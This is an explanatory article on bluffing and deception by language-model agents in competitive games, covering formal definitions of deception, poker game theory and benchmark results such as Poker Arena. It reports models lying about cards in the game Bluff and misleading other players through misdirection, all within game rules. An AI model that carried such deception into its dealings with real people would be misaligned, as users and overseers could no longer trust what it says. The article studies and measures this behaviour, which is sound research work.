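# Bluffing and deception by language-model agents in competitive games

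## What counts as a bluff

A bluff is a move or statement that makes a player look stronger or more resolved than it is, so that the opponent gives way. People bluff in poker, wage bargaining and diplomacy, and language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes bluff when researchers have them play against each other. The games include poker and other card games, alliance games in which players make and break agreements, hidden-role games in which some players conceal which side they are on, and simulated international crises. Most of the evidence dates from 2025 and 2026, and much of it comes from small or informal studies of models that newer ones have replaced.

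The clearest example of a bluff is playing a weak poker hand as if it were strong. Suppose two players each put one chip in the pot and draw one card that the other can't see. The higher card wins. The first player draws a three and bets two more chips anyway, just as she would with a king. Her opponent holds a nine and must either match the bet (call) or give up the pot (fold). He folds, and she takes the pot with the worse card.

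Her card is hidden information because she knows it and he does not. Her strategy is her plan for what to do with each card she might draw, and here it includes betting with some of the bad ones. His belief is the probability he gives to each card she might be holding. When the bluff works, it works through that belief, since he would have called at once if he had seen the three.

Researchers who study deceptive play often use their terms loosely. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that 39% of the 18 papers in an earlier review of deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition of deception.

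### Bluffs, feigned restraint, lies and false promises

A bluff can be an action or a statement. In a crisis game, for example, a government with few working missiles bluffs by announcing that it will fire if its rival crosses a river, and the rival doesn't cross.

Feigned restraint is the opposite pretence. A player acts or speaks as if it were weaker or less willing to attack than it is, so that its opponent becomes less cautious. For example, a poker player with the best possible hand declines to bet, and her opponent takes this for weakness, bets heavily and loses.

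A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. In the card game Bluff, for example, a player lies by laying a four and a nine face down and announcing two queens.

A false promise is a commitment that one player makes to another without intending to keep it. For example, a player in an alliance game might promise to leave a neighbour's harbour alone this year, having already decided to take it. The neighbour believes the promise and sends its fleet elsewhere.

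These categories overlap. A false promise is a lie about one's own plans, and a lie can support either a bluff or feigned restraint. But a bluff doesn't have to include a false statement. The woman with the three said nothing about her card, and her opponent drew a conclusion from her bet.

A false statement is not always a bluff, or even a lie, because the speaker may be wrong. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists error, jokes, fiction and role play among the ways of uttering a falsehood without lying. Language models often make errors, and a model that has lost track of its own cards will misreport them without seeking an advantage. A player may also announce a move in good faith and then change its mind. This produces the same signal-action gap, meaning a difference between the announced move and the actual move, as a promise the player never meant to keep.

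### Two formal definitions

Scholars disagree about whether deception requires an intention to deceive, and the two definitions most useful for games handle intention differently.

The economist Joel Sobel starts from beliefs. Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, describes a sender who knows some fact (the "state") and a receiver who does not. A message is a lie if it has an accepted meaning and the state falls outside that meaning. How the receiver reacts is irrelevant. Deception is a separate matter, and it depends entirely on how the receiver reads the message. A message m is deceptive if the sender had another message n available such that

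µ(· | m) = p µ(· | n) + (1 − p) ρ

Here µ(· | m) is the receiver's belief after m, p is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is a belief that assigns the true state zero probability. The receiver's belief after the alternative n must assign the true state a positive probability. The belief after m is a mix of the belief that n would have produced and a completely wrong one.

In the poker case, suppose that strong and weak cards are equally common, and that the first player bets all her strong cards and half her weak ones. Two thirds of her bets then come from strong cards, so when she bets, an opponent who knows her strategy perfectly gives a weak card a probability p of one third. If she had not bet, he would have been certain that her card was weak. Betting with a weak card therefore deceives him even though he reasons correctly, because it leaves him further from the truth than not betting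 would have.

For Sobel, a deceptive action is a bluff only if the sender would have had reason to change it had the receiver known the truth. Betting on the three qualifies, because an opponent who could see it would call. Unlike the everyday notion, this definition also covers feigned restraint, since Sobel's model does not rank states from weak to strong. But it excludes some boasts. In a game of pure cheap talk, where messages bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs, a boast can deceive but cannot be a bluff in equilibrium, where no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. If the receiver already knew the truth, the sender's choice of words would make no difference to the sender. This is awkward for agents that mostly talk, so the everyday definition, which covers both words and actions, is the better one to work with.

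The second definition is based on intention. A signaller S deceives a target T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the proposition, and S does not believe it. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward et al., 2023) proposed this definition, and *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates it with a worked example.

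Both "believes" and "intentionally" have behavioural meanings here, so that they can apply to a program. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the claim was false. An agent intends an outcome if the outcome explains its choice of strategy, meaning that the agent would be willing to use a different strategy if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

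The example is a small war game between S and T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, and T sees this before deciding whether to attack. T wants to attack only a weak S. S gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for doing what suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. In equilibrium, S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S therefore gets 2 points by defending, whereas it would be attacked and get only 1 if it retreated. If T were certain not to attack, a weak S would retreat and get 3. A weak S therefore defends in order to prevent the attack, which satisfies the condition on intention. T holds off just as it would if it had seen that S was strong. T's belief that S is strong is false and S does not share it, so S has deceived T.

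The verdict is the same under Sobel's definition, provided that T would read a retreat as weakness. Oddly, T thought S was 90% likely to be strong before the game began and still thinks so after seeing it defend. Defending deceives T because a retreat would have revealed that S was weak. An experimenter who looked only for a rise in the opponent's estimate would miss this deception.

### Four hard cases

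A player might tell its rival that it will hold its position next turn, mean it, and then see an opening and attack. Under Ward's definition, this is not deception, because the player believed what it said when it spoke. Sobel's definition is harder to apply. His model concerns facts that are already settled when the sender speaks, and he suggests extending it to intentions by letting messages refer to outcomes. The announcement was true and left the rival well informed if the relevant fact is the player's plan at that moment, but it was false and misleading if the relevant fact is the eventual move. A researcher who scores only the signal-action gap is using the second interpretation, perhaps unknowingly, and will count every change of mind as deceit.

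A true statement can also mislead. For example, a player planning to invade by sea might truthfully tell its neighbour that it has no army on their border. Neither Sobel's definition nor Ward's requires a false statement. This message meets Sobel's because a fuller one would have left the neighbour with a more accurate belief, and Ward's because the player meant to influence the neighbour's decision through a belief it knew to be false. Starace and colleagues built characters to mislead language-model players in a text role-playing game, and 95.8% of the successful deceptions relied on misdirection rather than fabrication, so checking for false statements would have missed nearly all of them.

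A bluff can be deceptive under both definitions even when the rules invite it, since neither definition mentions permission. Poker players consent to being bluffed, and nobody thinks worse of the woman with the three, but her bet still counts as deceptive. I think this is a strength of the definitions, as long as readers do not take "deceptive" as an accusation. Counting permitted bluffs also limits what a bluff can reveal about a model. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) points out that assigning a goal to a character in the prompt does not in itself make it the model's goal.

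The last case is a false signal that nobody sees in time. Suppose two players choose their moves simultaneously, and one player's announcement reaches the other only afterwards. The announcement may well be a lie, but it is not deception under Sobel's definition, because the rival's belief could not have depended on it, or under Ward's, because it could not have caused the rival's decision. The same holds if the rival hears the announcement and ignores it. Sobel discusses a model by the economist Vincent Crawford in which one player announces its next move in a game of pure conflict. Between fully rational players, the announcement carries no information and deceives nobody, but if some listeners take words literally, false announcements deceive them. Some researchers would count the unseen signal as deception anyway. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) starts from a psychological definition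 of deception as a deliberate attempt, "whether successful or not".

### How a language-model agent plays

A language-model agent is a language model that receives a game state, chooses moves and, in some games, sends messages to other players. An ordinary program runs the game. Each turn, it gives the model a text prompt with the rules, the model's own cards or forces, the history so far and the legal moves. Many current models first write out reasoning that the opponent does not see. The model then writes any message and its move. The program reads the move, updates the game and prepares a prompt for the other player.

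Researchers can save the text at every step, which gives them a far fuller record than they would get from a human card player. They can check the prompt to see what information the model had, look for a plan in its private reasoning, and compare its message with its move. They can also ask the opponent to predict the model's next move before seeing it, and rerun the model from the same point in the game.

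*The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) tests four fairly small reasoning models in five settings, one of which is the card game Bluff. The prompts never asked for deception. The researchers could see the hidden cards, so they labeled a turn as deceptive whenever the rank the model announced did not match the cards it played. They ran each situation repeatedly and kept those in which the same model sometimes told the truth and sometimes did not. Since a model can do either in the same situation, one false claim in one game is weak evidence of a settled strategy.

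The private reasoning also needs careful interpretation, although it is better evidence than a later explanation because it comes before the move. In Shkolnikov's example, a model agrees to pick a secret number, says only that it has done so, and names seven several turns later. That answer does not show that the model had already chosen seven when it said it had picked a number. A model's beliefs are no easier to determine, partly because, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes, models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

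### Three tests of success

When someone reports that a model "bluffed successfully", the claim may rest on any of three findings:

1. The player sent a false signal.
2. The opponent believed it.
3. The player gained because of that belief.

A signal here is anything a player announces or shows about its strength or its next move, so a bet can be a false signal. To check whether a signal is false, a researcher compares it with the player's hidden cards or, for an announced move, with the best available evidence of what the player planned to do. To check whether the opponent believed the signal, the researcher needs the opponent's forecast or a rerun that shows whether the opponent acts differently when it learns the truth. To measure the gain, the researcher compares what the player earned with what it would have earned if the opponent had not been deceived.

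The woman with the three passes all of these tests. Her opponent thought her hand was strong and folded a nine, so she won a pot she would otherwise have lost. If he had held a two, he would also have folded, perhaps believing her just as firmly, but her three would have won that pot without a bet. If he had held an ace, he might have thought her hand was strong and called anyway, and she would have lost money even though he believed her.

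Published measures of bluffing often combine separate findings. *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg, 2025) studies two game-playing algorithms, neither of them a language model, in a simplified form of poker. Under its definition, a player attempts a bluff if its hand is weaker than the observer would expect from the action, and if the action has a higher expected payoff than checking or calling. The payoff condition excludes reckless bluffs, which lose money on average. An attempted bluff counts as successful if the opponent folds immediately.

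*AI Deception*, a November 2025 survey by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, comes closer to keeping the parts distinct. Its definition requires a signal, a mistaken belief, an action that makes sense given that belief, and at least a potential benefit to the sender. It does not require intention, and a deception that gained nothing can still qualify. Merrill and Srivastava's label for the card game is narrower. It establishes that the model made a false claim about its cards, but not whether an opponent would have believed or challenged the claim.

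## Why a good player bluffs, and how often

Good poker players bluff regularly, even though they sometimes lose bets on hopeless hands by doing so. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the original analysis in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the founding book of game theory, which works through several simplified forms of poker. *The emergence of bluff in poker-like games* (2009) recounts the two motives they saw for bluffing. One is to look strong when weak, which can win a pot that the player's cards would have lost. The other is to look weak when strong, since an opponent who has seen a player bet on a weak hand will be more willing to call when she bets on a strong one.

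In the simplest model of poker, a player who bluffs at the right rate makes no profit from the bluffs themselves. She benefits only because her opponent calls her good hands more often than if she never bluffed.

### The rule for one final bet

Suppose one bet remains and the pot holds P chips. The bettor has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and only she knows which. She can check, in which case the better hand takes the pot, or she can bet b chips. If she bets, her opponent folds or calls. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, solve this game with what they call the indifference principle. Each player chooses frequencies that leave the opponent with no reason to prefer one option to the other.

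The caller's side comes first. Let q be the share of her bets that are bluffs. If he calls, he wins the pot and her bet, P + b, when she is bluffing, and loses b when she is not. His average gain from calling is

q(P + b) − (1 − q)b

Folding gains him nothing, so he is indifferent when this expression equals zero, which happens at

q = b/(P + 2b)

If fewer of her bets are bluffs, he should always fold. If more are, he should always call.

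The bettor's side works the same way. Let f be the probability that he folds. A bluff wins P chips when he folds and loses b when he calls, while checking a worthless hand earns nothing. The bluff breaks even when

fP − (1 − f)b = 0, or f = b/(P + b)

She should bluff with every worthless hand if he folds more often than this, and never bluff if he folds less often. Neither extreme can last between two good players, because either one gives him a reason to change how often he folds.

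### A worked example

In a simple example, a player can bet 100 into a pot of 100. The player holds an unbeatable hand on 30% of deals and a worthless one on the other 70%.

If the player never bluffs, she bets only with an unbeatable hand, and an opponent who knows this always folds when she bets. She wins the 100 already in the pot on 30% of deals and nothing on the rest, so she averages 30 per deal.

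Now she adds some bluffs. By the first formula, bluffs should make up 100/(100 + 200), or one third, of her bets. Her strong hands account for 30% of deals, so her bluffs should account for another 15%. That means betting with about 21% of her worthless hands. By the second formula, her opponent folds 100/(100 + 100), or half the time. Her results are then:

- With a strong hand, she wins 100 when he folds and 200 when he calls, an average of 150. Over 30% of deals, this contributes 45.
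- With a bluff, she wins 100 half the time and loses 100 half the time. Over 15% of deals, this contributes nothing.
- On the remaining 55% of deals, she checks and loses the pot, which also contributes nothing.

Her average has risen from 30 to 45 per deal, even though the bluffs themselves earned nothing. Her opponent can no longer fold to every bet without giving up too many pots, so he now calls half the time when she bets a strong hand.

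The table shows her average result per deal for several rates of bluffing, against opponents who respond in different ways.

| Bluffs as a share of all deals | Opponent always folds | Opponent always calls | Opponent calls half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| 15% | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 30% | 60 | 30 | 45 |
| 70% (every worthless hand) | 100 | −10 | 45 |

If she bluffs at a rate of 15%, she earns 45 whatever he does. At any other rate, her strategy is exploitable, meaning that an opponent who knows it can hold her to less. He can hold her to 45 by calling half the time, however often she bluffs. These two strategies form the equilibrium.

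The example also complicates the third test of a successful bluff, whether the player gained because of the opponent's belief. A researcher who counted only the chips won and lost on bluffs would conclude that an expert's bluffing was worthless. To find the benefit, the researcher would also have to count the chips won and lost on strong hands.

### What changes the rate

How often a player should bluff depends heavily on how often she has a strong hand. *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* gives the same rule with an example in which a player has a 25% chance of holding the winning hand and can bet the size of the pot. She should bluff with one in six of her losing hands. A player who is strong on at least two thirds of deals can bet every hand, because bluffs still make up no more than a third of her bets, and her opponent should always fold.

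A player can bluff more often when her bets are larger, because a caller who has to pay more needs a better chance of winning. In the worked example, if she bet 50, bluffs could make up only a quarter of her bets, and she would average 40 per deal. If she bet 200, bluffs could make up 40% of her bets, and she would average 50. She must bet the same amount with strong and worthless hands, though, or the size of the bet will reveal which she has.

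Further rounds of betting raise the bluffing rate again. Suppose she can bet 100 now and, if her opponent calls, another 300 afterwards. Under Ferguson and Ferguson's solution for two pot-sized bets, she should open with about 54% of her worthless hands, which makes more than half of her opening bets bluffs. If he calls, she should bet again with only 40% of those bluffs and give up on the rest. Giving up on them is part of the best strategy, though an observer might mistake it for a loss of nerve.

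In the model, both players know exactly how likely the bettor is to have a strong hand, which Ferguson and Ferguson admit would be remarkable at a real table. A real opponent can also infer something about the bettor's cards from his own, and a human bettor may give herself away by hesitating. The model covers only bets, which lose chips when they fail, so it doesn't explain when to believe a spoken threat or how a reputation forms.

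### Which hands to bluff with

Von Neumann's own model has a range of hands instead of two kinds. Each player puts in one chip and receives a random number between 0 and 1. The first player bets a fixed amount or checks, and if she checks, the higher number takes the pot. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, give the solution for a bet the size of the pot. She bets with her best hands (above 7/9) and her worst (below 1/9), and checks the rest. Her opponent calls with anything above 5/9. As before, one third of her bets are bluffs, and she wins an average of one ninth of a chip per deal.

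A good player bluffs with her very worst hands. A bluff will almost certainly lose if the opponent calls, whether the hand is terrible or merely poor. After a check, however, a middling hand sometimes wins, so she saves those hands for checking. In an earlier model by the mathematician Émile Borel, a player who doesn't bet forfeits the pot, so she has no reason to save them. In that model, it is slightly better to bluff with the best of the weak hands, in case the opponent mistakenly calls with something worse.

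The woman who bet two chips on a three was playing almost exactly von Neumann's game. Her bet and her opponent's fold were both reasonable, because if the thirteen ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, her three is right at the edge of the hands she should bluff with, and his nine is at the edge of the hands he should call with.

Neither player in this model needs to act at random, since the hidden cards already make the betting hard to read. Norman shows in *Bluffing as a mixed strategy* that this result depends on allowing only one size of bet. If the first player can choose among many sizes, von Neumann's equilibrium no longer exists, and in Norman's solution that player bluffs with low hands only some of the time, at random.

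### Kuhn's three-card poker

Harold Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950) solves a game small enough to analyse completely. The deck has three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Each player puts in one chip and draws a card. The first player bets one chip or passes. If she bets, the second player calls or folds. If she passes, he can bet one chip or pass too. If he bets, she calls or folds. If he passes, the higher card wins.

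Some decisions are easy. Nobody should call with a 1 or fold a 3. Betting with a 2 gains nothing, because a sensible opponent will call only with the 3. The interesting decisions are when to bluff with a 1, when to call with a 2, and whether the first player should bet a 3 immediately or pass and hope her opponent bets.

The first player has many equilibrium strategies. She can bet a 3 with any probability γ between 0 and 1, as long as she adjusts the rest of her play to match:

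- She bluffs with a 1 with probability γ/3.
- If she passes with a 2 and her opponent bets, she calls with probability (γ + 1)/3.

Her bluffing frequency can therefore be anything from 0 to 1/3. The second player has only one equilibrium strategy. When the first player passes, he bluffs one third of the time with a 1, and when she bets, he calls one third of the time with a 2. The value of the game is −1/18, so the first player loses an average of one chip every 18 deals. Kuhn thought this was probably because she has to act first.

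The formulas for a single bet still hold here. With a pot of 2 and a bet of 1, bluffs should make up one quarter of all bets, so the first player bets the 3 three times as often as the 1. The opponent should fold to a bluff one third of the time. When the first player bluffs with the 1, the opponent holds the 2 half the time and folds it two thirds of the time, which gives one third overall.

So a player who never bluffs isn't necessarily making a mistake. If γ is 0, the first player always passes at first, even with a 3, a feigned restraint that Kuhn called underbidding. She loses no more on average than a player who bluffs with a third of her 1s. She can do without bluffs only because she has also given up honest opening bets, which bluffs would protect by giving her opponent a reason to call.

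The size of the bet also determines whether the first player should bluff at all here. When the bet is smaller than the initial stake, she should always bet a 3 and bluff at one particular rate. When it is between one and two times the stake, she should never bluff and should always pass with a 3, though the second player should still bluff. A small change to the rules can therefore turn a correct bluffing rate into a poor one, so comparing an agent's bluffing rates across different games is not very informative unless the right rate for each game is known.

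### Equilibrium play and exploitation

An equilibrium strategy protects a player against the best possible opponent, but she can earn more from a bad one by bluffing more if he folds too much and never bluffing if he always calls. If the opponent in the earlier example, with its pot of 100, folds to 70% of bets, each bluff earns an average of 40. The equilibrium bettor still makes only 45 per deal, because he also calls her strong hands less often, and that loss cancels her gain from bluffing. She would make 67 by bluffing with every worthless hand. If he never folds, she does best by not bluffing, which earns her 60.

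Exploiting an opponent is risky because it leaves the player open to exploitation too. If the opponent who folds too often notices and starts calling every bet, the player who bluffs with everything will go from making 67 per deal to losing 10.

In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) measured how much a program can gain by adapting to weak opponents. Their program learned by playing against earlier versions of itself and a set of deliberately flawed players, and it could see the earlier hands of each match. In Leduc hold'em, a small form of poker, it won about 1.0 big blinds (the standard unit of stakes) per hand from the flawed players. A comparable program that ignored past hands and had trained only against versions of itself won about 0.5. In Kuhn's game, the figures were 0.38 and 0.03. The program also stayed close to equilibrium results against strong opponents. But the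 flawed players never changed their strategies, so these results don't show how well exploitation works against an opponent who notices it.

A match against a perfect opponent can also hide a faulty bluffing rate. In the last column of the table above, the bettor earns 45 however often she bluffs. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) distinguish expected-value mistakes, which lose chips even to an equilibrium player, from frequency mistakes, which are reasonable moves made too often or too rarely. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always chooses rock makes no expected-value mistakes. She breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random but loses every round to one who has noticed her pattern. Provost and colleagues test language models against a near-equilibrium program that doesn't adapt, so they say their results capture only expected-value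 mistakes. The match score could therefore miss a language model that bluffs far too rarely.

### Why a high success rate can be a bad sign

The success rate of a player's bluffs is a poor measure of the player's skill at bluffing. At equilibrium, the opponent folds to a bluff of half the pot one third of the time, to a pot-sized bluff half the time, and to a bluff of twice the pot two thirds of the time. These rates vary with the size of the bet and don't measure how convincing the bluffer is.

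If a player in the worked example bluffs on only 2% of deals, bluffs make up about 6% of her bets, and a well-informed opponent folds every time she bets. All of her bluffs succeed, but she averages only 32 chips per deal, while the equilibrium player averages 45 even though half of her bluffs fail. A 90% success rate for pot-sized bluffs would mean that each one earned 80 chips on average, and that the player should have bluffed more often. A player with such a high success rate either bluffs so rarely that her opponents are right to believe her, or has not taken advantage of opponents who fold too much.

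Some tests of language models reward bluffs that succeed. *Poker Arena* (2026) gives the largest weight in its bluffing score, 40%, to the share of bluffs that make every opponent fold. A model could do well on that part of the score by bluffing only when a bluff was almost certain to work. A more informative measure would report how often the model bluffed, how large its bets were relative to the pot, and how often opponents folded when it bet with strong hands as well as weak ones.

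### How algorithms learn to bluff

A programmer can tell a poker program to bluff. The program in *Bayesian Poker* (2013), for instance, had a fixed 5% chance of bluffing in the last round of betting. But programs can also learn to bluff without being told to. *Learning to Bluff* (2007) describes agents that did so in a card game with trumps, and presents bluffing as simply a way of playing the odds.

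Začiragić and colleagues studied two methods that learn to bluff in different ways. The first is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). At each decision point, a CFR program keeps a running total, called "regret", of how much better it would have done with each of the other actions. It then chooses actions with high regret more often. Suppose an opponent folds to 80% of pot-sized bets in the worked example. A program that keeps checking its worthless hands will calculate that a bet would have earned an average of 60, so it starts to bet some of them. If the opponent is also a CFR program, it will then calculate that it should have called more often, and as it calls more, the bluffs earn less. The two strategies swing back and forth, but in a two-player game like this one, their averages over many rounds approach an equilibrium.

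The second method is a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the payoff of each action in each situation. The program normally takes the action with the highest estimate. It also makes some random moves, especially early in training, and these occasionally include a bet on a bad hand. If the opponent folds often enough, the estimate for that bet rises and the program begins to choose it for its estimated payoff instead of at random. Neither method represents deception or the opponent's state of mind.

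The researchers had one program of each type play the other in 100,000 training games and then 100,000 evaluation games. They used a version of Leduc hold'em with a full 52-card deck. Each player has one private card, and a single shared card appears between two rounds of betting. The researchers counted bluffs in two ways. The simpler method counted any raise with an unpaired card below a ten, and the stricter one approximated the formal definition of an attempted bluff described earlier.

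CFR attempted more bluffs than DQN under both methods, but their success rates were similar:

| Program | Success rate, simple count | Success rate, stricter count |
|---|---|---|
| CFR | 36% | 37% |
| DQN | 34% | 39% |

Začiragić and colleagues suggest that CFR bluffed more because equilibrium play requires a player to be unpredictable, while DQN bluffed only when it predicted an immediate profit. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. CFR normally plays both sides of the game, but here DQN chose the opponent's moves. The researchers also acknowledge that the training was too short to guarantee equilibrium play. The simple count also includes raises with a nine as bluffs, even though a nine beats more than half of the other cards in the deck before the shared card appears. CFR's counted bluffs were most common with sevens, eights and nines, so some of them may have been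 ordinary bets on decent cards.

The success rates of CFR and DQN each depend on how often the other program folds, so similar rates don't necessarily mean similar skill, though the researchers read them that way. Whether 36% is a good rate depends on the sizes of the bet and the pot. With a hopeless hand and a bet of four chips, a bluff that works 36% of the time makes money only if the pot already holds more than about seven chips.

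## How language models bluff in poker and other card games

Language models bluff at poker, and some of their bluffs work. Researchers have counted very few of these bluffs, but the limited evidence suggests that the leading models of early 2026 bet on weak hands less often than a good player would.

Most of the tests use no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards follow in three stages: three together (the flop), one more (the turn) and a last one (the river). Players bet before the flop and after each stage, and they can bet as many chips as they have. Two players must place bets, called blinds, before they see their cards. If more than one player remains at the end, the best five-card hand wins.

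### Counting bluffs in Poker Arena

*Poker Arena* seated seven models at one table for 50 sessions of 20 hands each. Every model started each session with 1,000 chips, and the blinds rose every five hands. The prompts called the opponents "Player 1", "Player 2" and so on, so a model couldn't rely on what it had read about a rival. They also showed how often each opponent had played and raised. With each move, the model wrote two or three sentences of reasoning that the other players did not see.

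The researchers counted a bluff whenever a model bet or raised after the flop with less than a 35% chance of winning. A program estimated that chance by dealing out the remaining cards at random 1,000 times. Each model then received a bluffing score between 0 and 1, which combined four measures:

- **Success (40%)** is the share of bluffs that made every remaining opponent fold.
- **Intent (25%)** is the share in which the model's reasoning showed that it knew its hand was weak. Another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged this.
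- **Board (20%)** is the share made when the shared cards looked favourable for a bluff, for example because they included an ace or a pair.
- **Weak calls (15%)** compares how often the model called with less than a 35% chance of winning with how often it bluffed.

Grok 4 had the highest score, 0.83, but that score is based on only six bluffs, well below the paper's threshold of 20 for full confidence. Four of the six worked, so Grok's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 96%. The judge classified all six as intentional, and five came on favourable boards. The paper gives these counts only for Grok, so it doesn't show how often the other six models bluffed or how often they succeeded.

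Some parts of the score are also questionable. About 83% of possible flops meet the paper's definition of a favourable board, so a player who picked flops at random would do about as well on that measure as Grok did. The measure of weak calls falls as a model bluffs more. If Grok had bluffed twice as often with the same success, its score would have dropped from 0.83 to about 0.76. The paper also says the judge of intent comes from a different model family than the contestants, but GPT-5.4 was one of the seven players.

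Bluffs made up 5.5% of Grok's bets and raises after the flop, or about one in 18. In the simple model of a final bet, a player who bets half the pot should be bluffing a quarter of the time. The comparison is rough, because players should bluff less against several opponents. The count may also have missed some bluffs, because the earliest sessions did not record the chance of winning. Still, Grok seldom bet on a very weak hand, although it was the most aggressive player at the table, with more than three bets and raises for every call.

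### A bluff with the better hand

One hand that the paper presents as a successful bluff shows why it helps to separate the false signal from the gain. Grok held an ace and an eight, and DeepSeek V3.1 held a king and a jack. The flop was a two, a ten and a three. Grok wrote that the flop had completely missed its hand and bet 40 chips, which DeepSeek called. The turn was another two, and Grok bet 105, reasoning that cautious players fold to repeated bets. DeepSeek took the large bet as a sign of strength and folded.

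Grok bet as if its hand were stronger than it had judged it to be, and DeepSeek treated the bet as a sign of strength. But Grok already had the better hand, because neither player had matched a shared card and Grok's ace beat DeepSeek's king. Only six of the 44 unseen cards would have put DeepSeek ahead on the river. Grok would therefore have won about 86% of the time if both players had checked to the end, so the bet gained it much less than the size of the pot suggests. It is also unclear how this hand could have met the paper's 35% rule.

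The rule can also miss bluffs. In Claude Opus 4.6's most profitable session, Grok raised before the flop while Claude held an ace and a queen. Claude had noted that this opponent tended to fold to further raises, even with strong hands. Claude raised again, Grok folded, and Claude later won the pot against GPT-5.4. Claude had estimated that it would win only about 40% of the time against a strong hand, so its raise was partly a bluff. The researchers did not count it because it came before the flop.

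### Whether the best bluffer won the most chips

Grok came second in chips, far behind Claude. The table shows each model's total over the 50 sessions, with a 95% confidence interval.

| Model | Sessions won | Net chips | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 | +15,730 | +6,720 to +26,351 |
| Grok 4 | 8 | +3,705 | −2,623 to +9,957 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5 | −937 | −6,141 to +4,398 |
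| GPT-5.4 | 9 | −1,060 | −7,730 to +5,945 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | −2,095 | −7,240 to +3,205 |
| Qwen3-max | 7 | −2,785 | −8,028 to +2,701 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 | −12,558 | −18,206 to −6,693 |

Only Claude's gain and Kimi's loss are clearly more than luck. Grok's result is consistent with a small loss, so it doesn't show that good bluffing wins chips. Even a larger sample might not show this if it only compared bluff success rates with chips won, because much of the benefit of bluffing comes from opponents calling more often when the bluffer has a strong hand.

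In other tournaments, models have done well with different styles. In Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025), 17 models played 20,000 hands at tables of ten. Grok 4.1 Fast was the most aggressive, betting or raising on 57% of its decisions after the flop. GPT-5.2 finished first with steady aggression, while Gemini 3 Flash came third with a much more cautious style. These results don't separate bluffs from other bets, however, and a model that bets often may simply be holding good cards.

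OpenAI's o3 won a separate five-day tournament between nine models with the most consistent play, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*, which reported that most of the models struggled with bluffing. Another news report, tbreak's *openai o3 wins ai poker tournament*, described a Grok model that bluffed often, ran into strong hands and still finished third. In Poker Arena, by contrast, Grok bluffed only six times in 1,000 hands. The versions and opponents may have differed, and the journalist probably defined a bluff more broadly than as a bet with less than a 35% chance of winning.

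Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle held a two-player hold'em tournament in February 2026 as part of Game Arena, a series of public contests between models. Eight models competed over three days of livestreams with commentary from professional players (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). Kelly presents poker as a test of risk management and Werewolf, a hidden-role game, as the test of deception. Experts can explain why a particular bluff worked, but measuring how often a model bluffs, and whether that rate is sensible, takes more than a few featured hands.

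### Play against a near-equilibrium opponent

Provost and colleagues gave every model the same opponent to remove one source of confusion. Each model played 5,000 two-player hands against GTO Wizard AI, their near-equilibrium program, and both sides began every hand with 200 big blinds. The program had beaten Slumbot, the last winner of the Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands. Strong professionals win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands.

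The researchers used a method called AIVAT to reduce the effect of luck. Because they know the program's whole strategy, AIVAT can average the result over the hands the program could have held, instead of using only the hand it actually held. It then subtracts estimates of how lucky the model was with the cards and with the program's random choices.

GPT-5.4 won 29.05 big blinds per 100 hands, but correcting for luck turned this into a loss of 17.84. Averaging over the program's possible hands reduced the win rate to 5.52. The correction then subtracted 9.59 for the model's luck with the cards and 13.77 for its luck with the program's choices.

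All of the models lost once the researchers had adjusted for luck. The table gives results in big blinds per 100 hands.

| Player | Actual result | Luck-adjusted result | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −22.2 | −18.2 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
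| Claude Opus 4.5 | −12.5 | −22.3 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −44.7 | −30.1 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −24.7 | −39.2 | 4.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −53.2 | −41.4 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −54.9 | −57.5 | 6.9 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −85.7 | −60.0 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | −58.7 | −60.9 | 7.6 |
| A program that always folds | −63.1 | −64.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | −159.1 | −107.9 | 9.1 |
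| GPT-4 | −173.1 | −136.2 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −190.2 | −189.7 | 15.3 |

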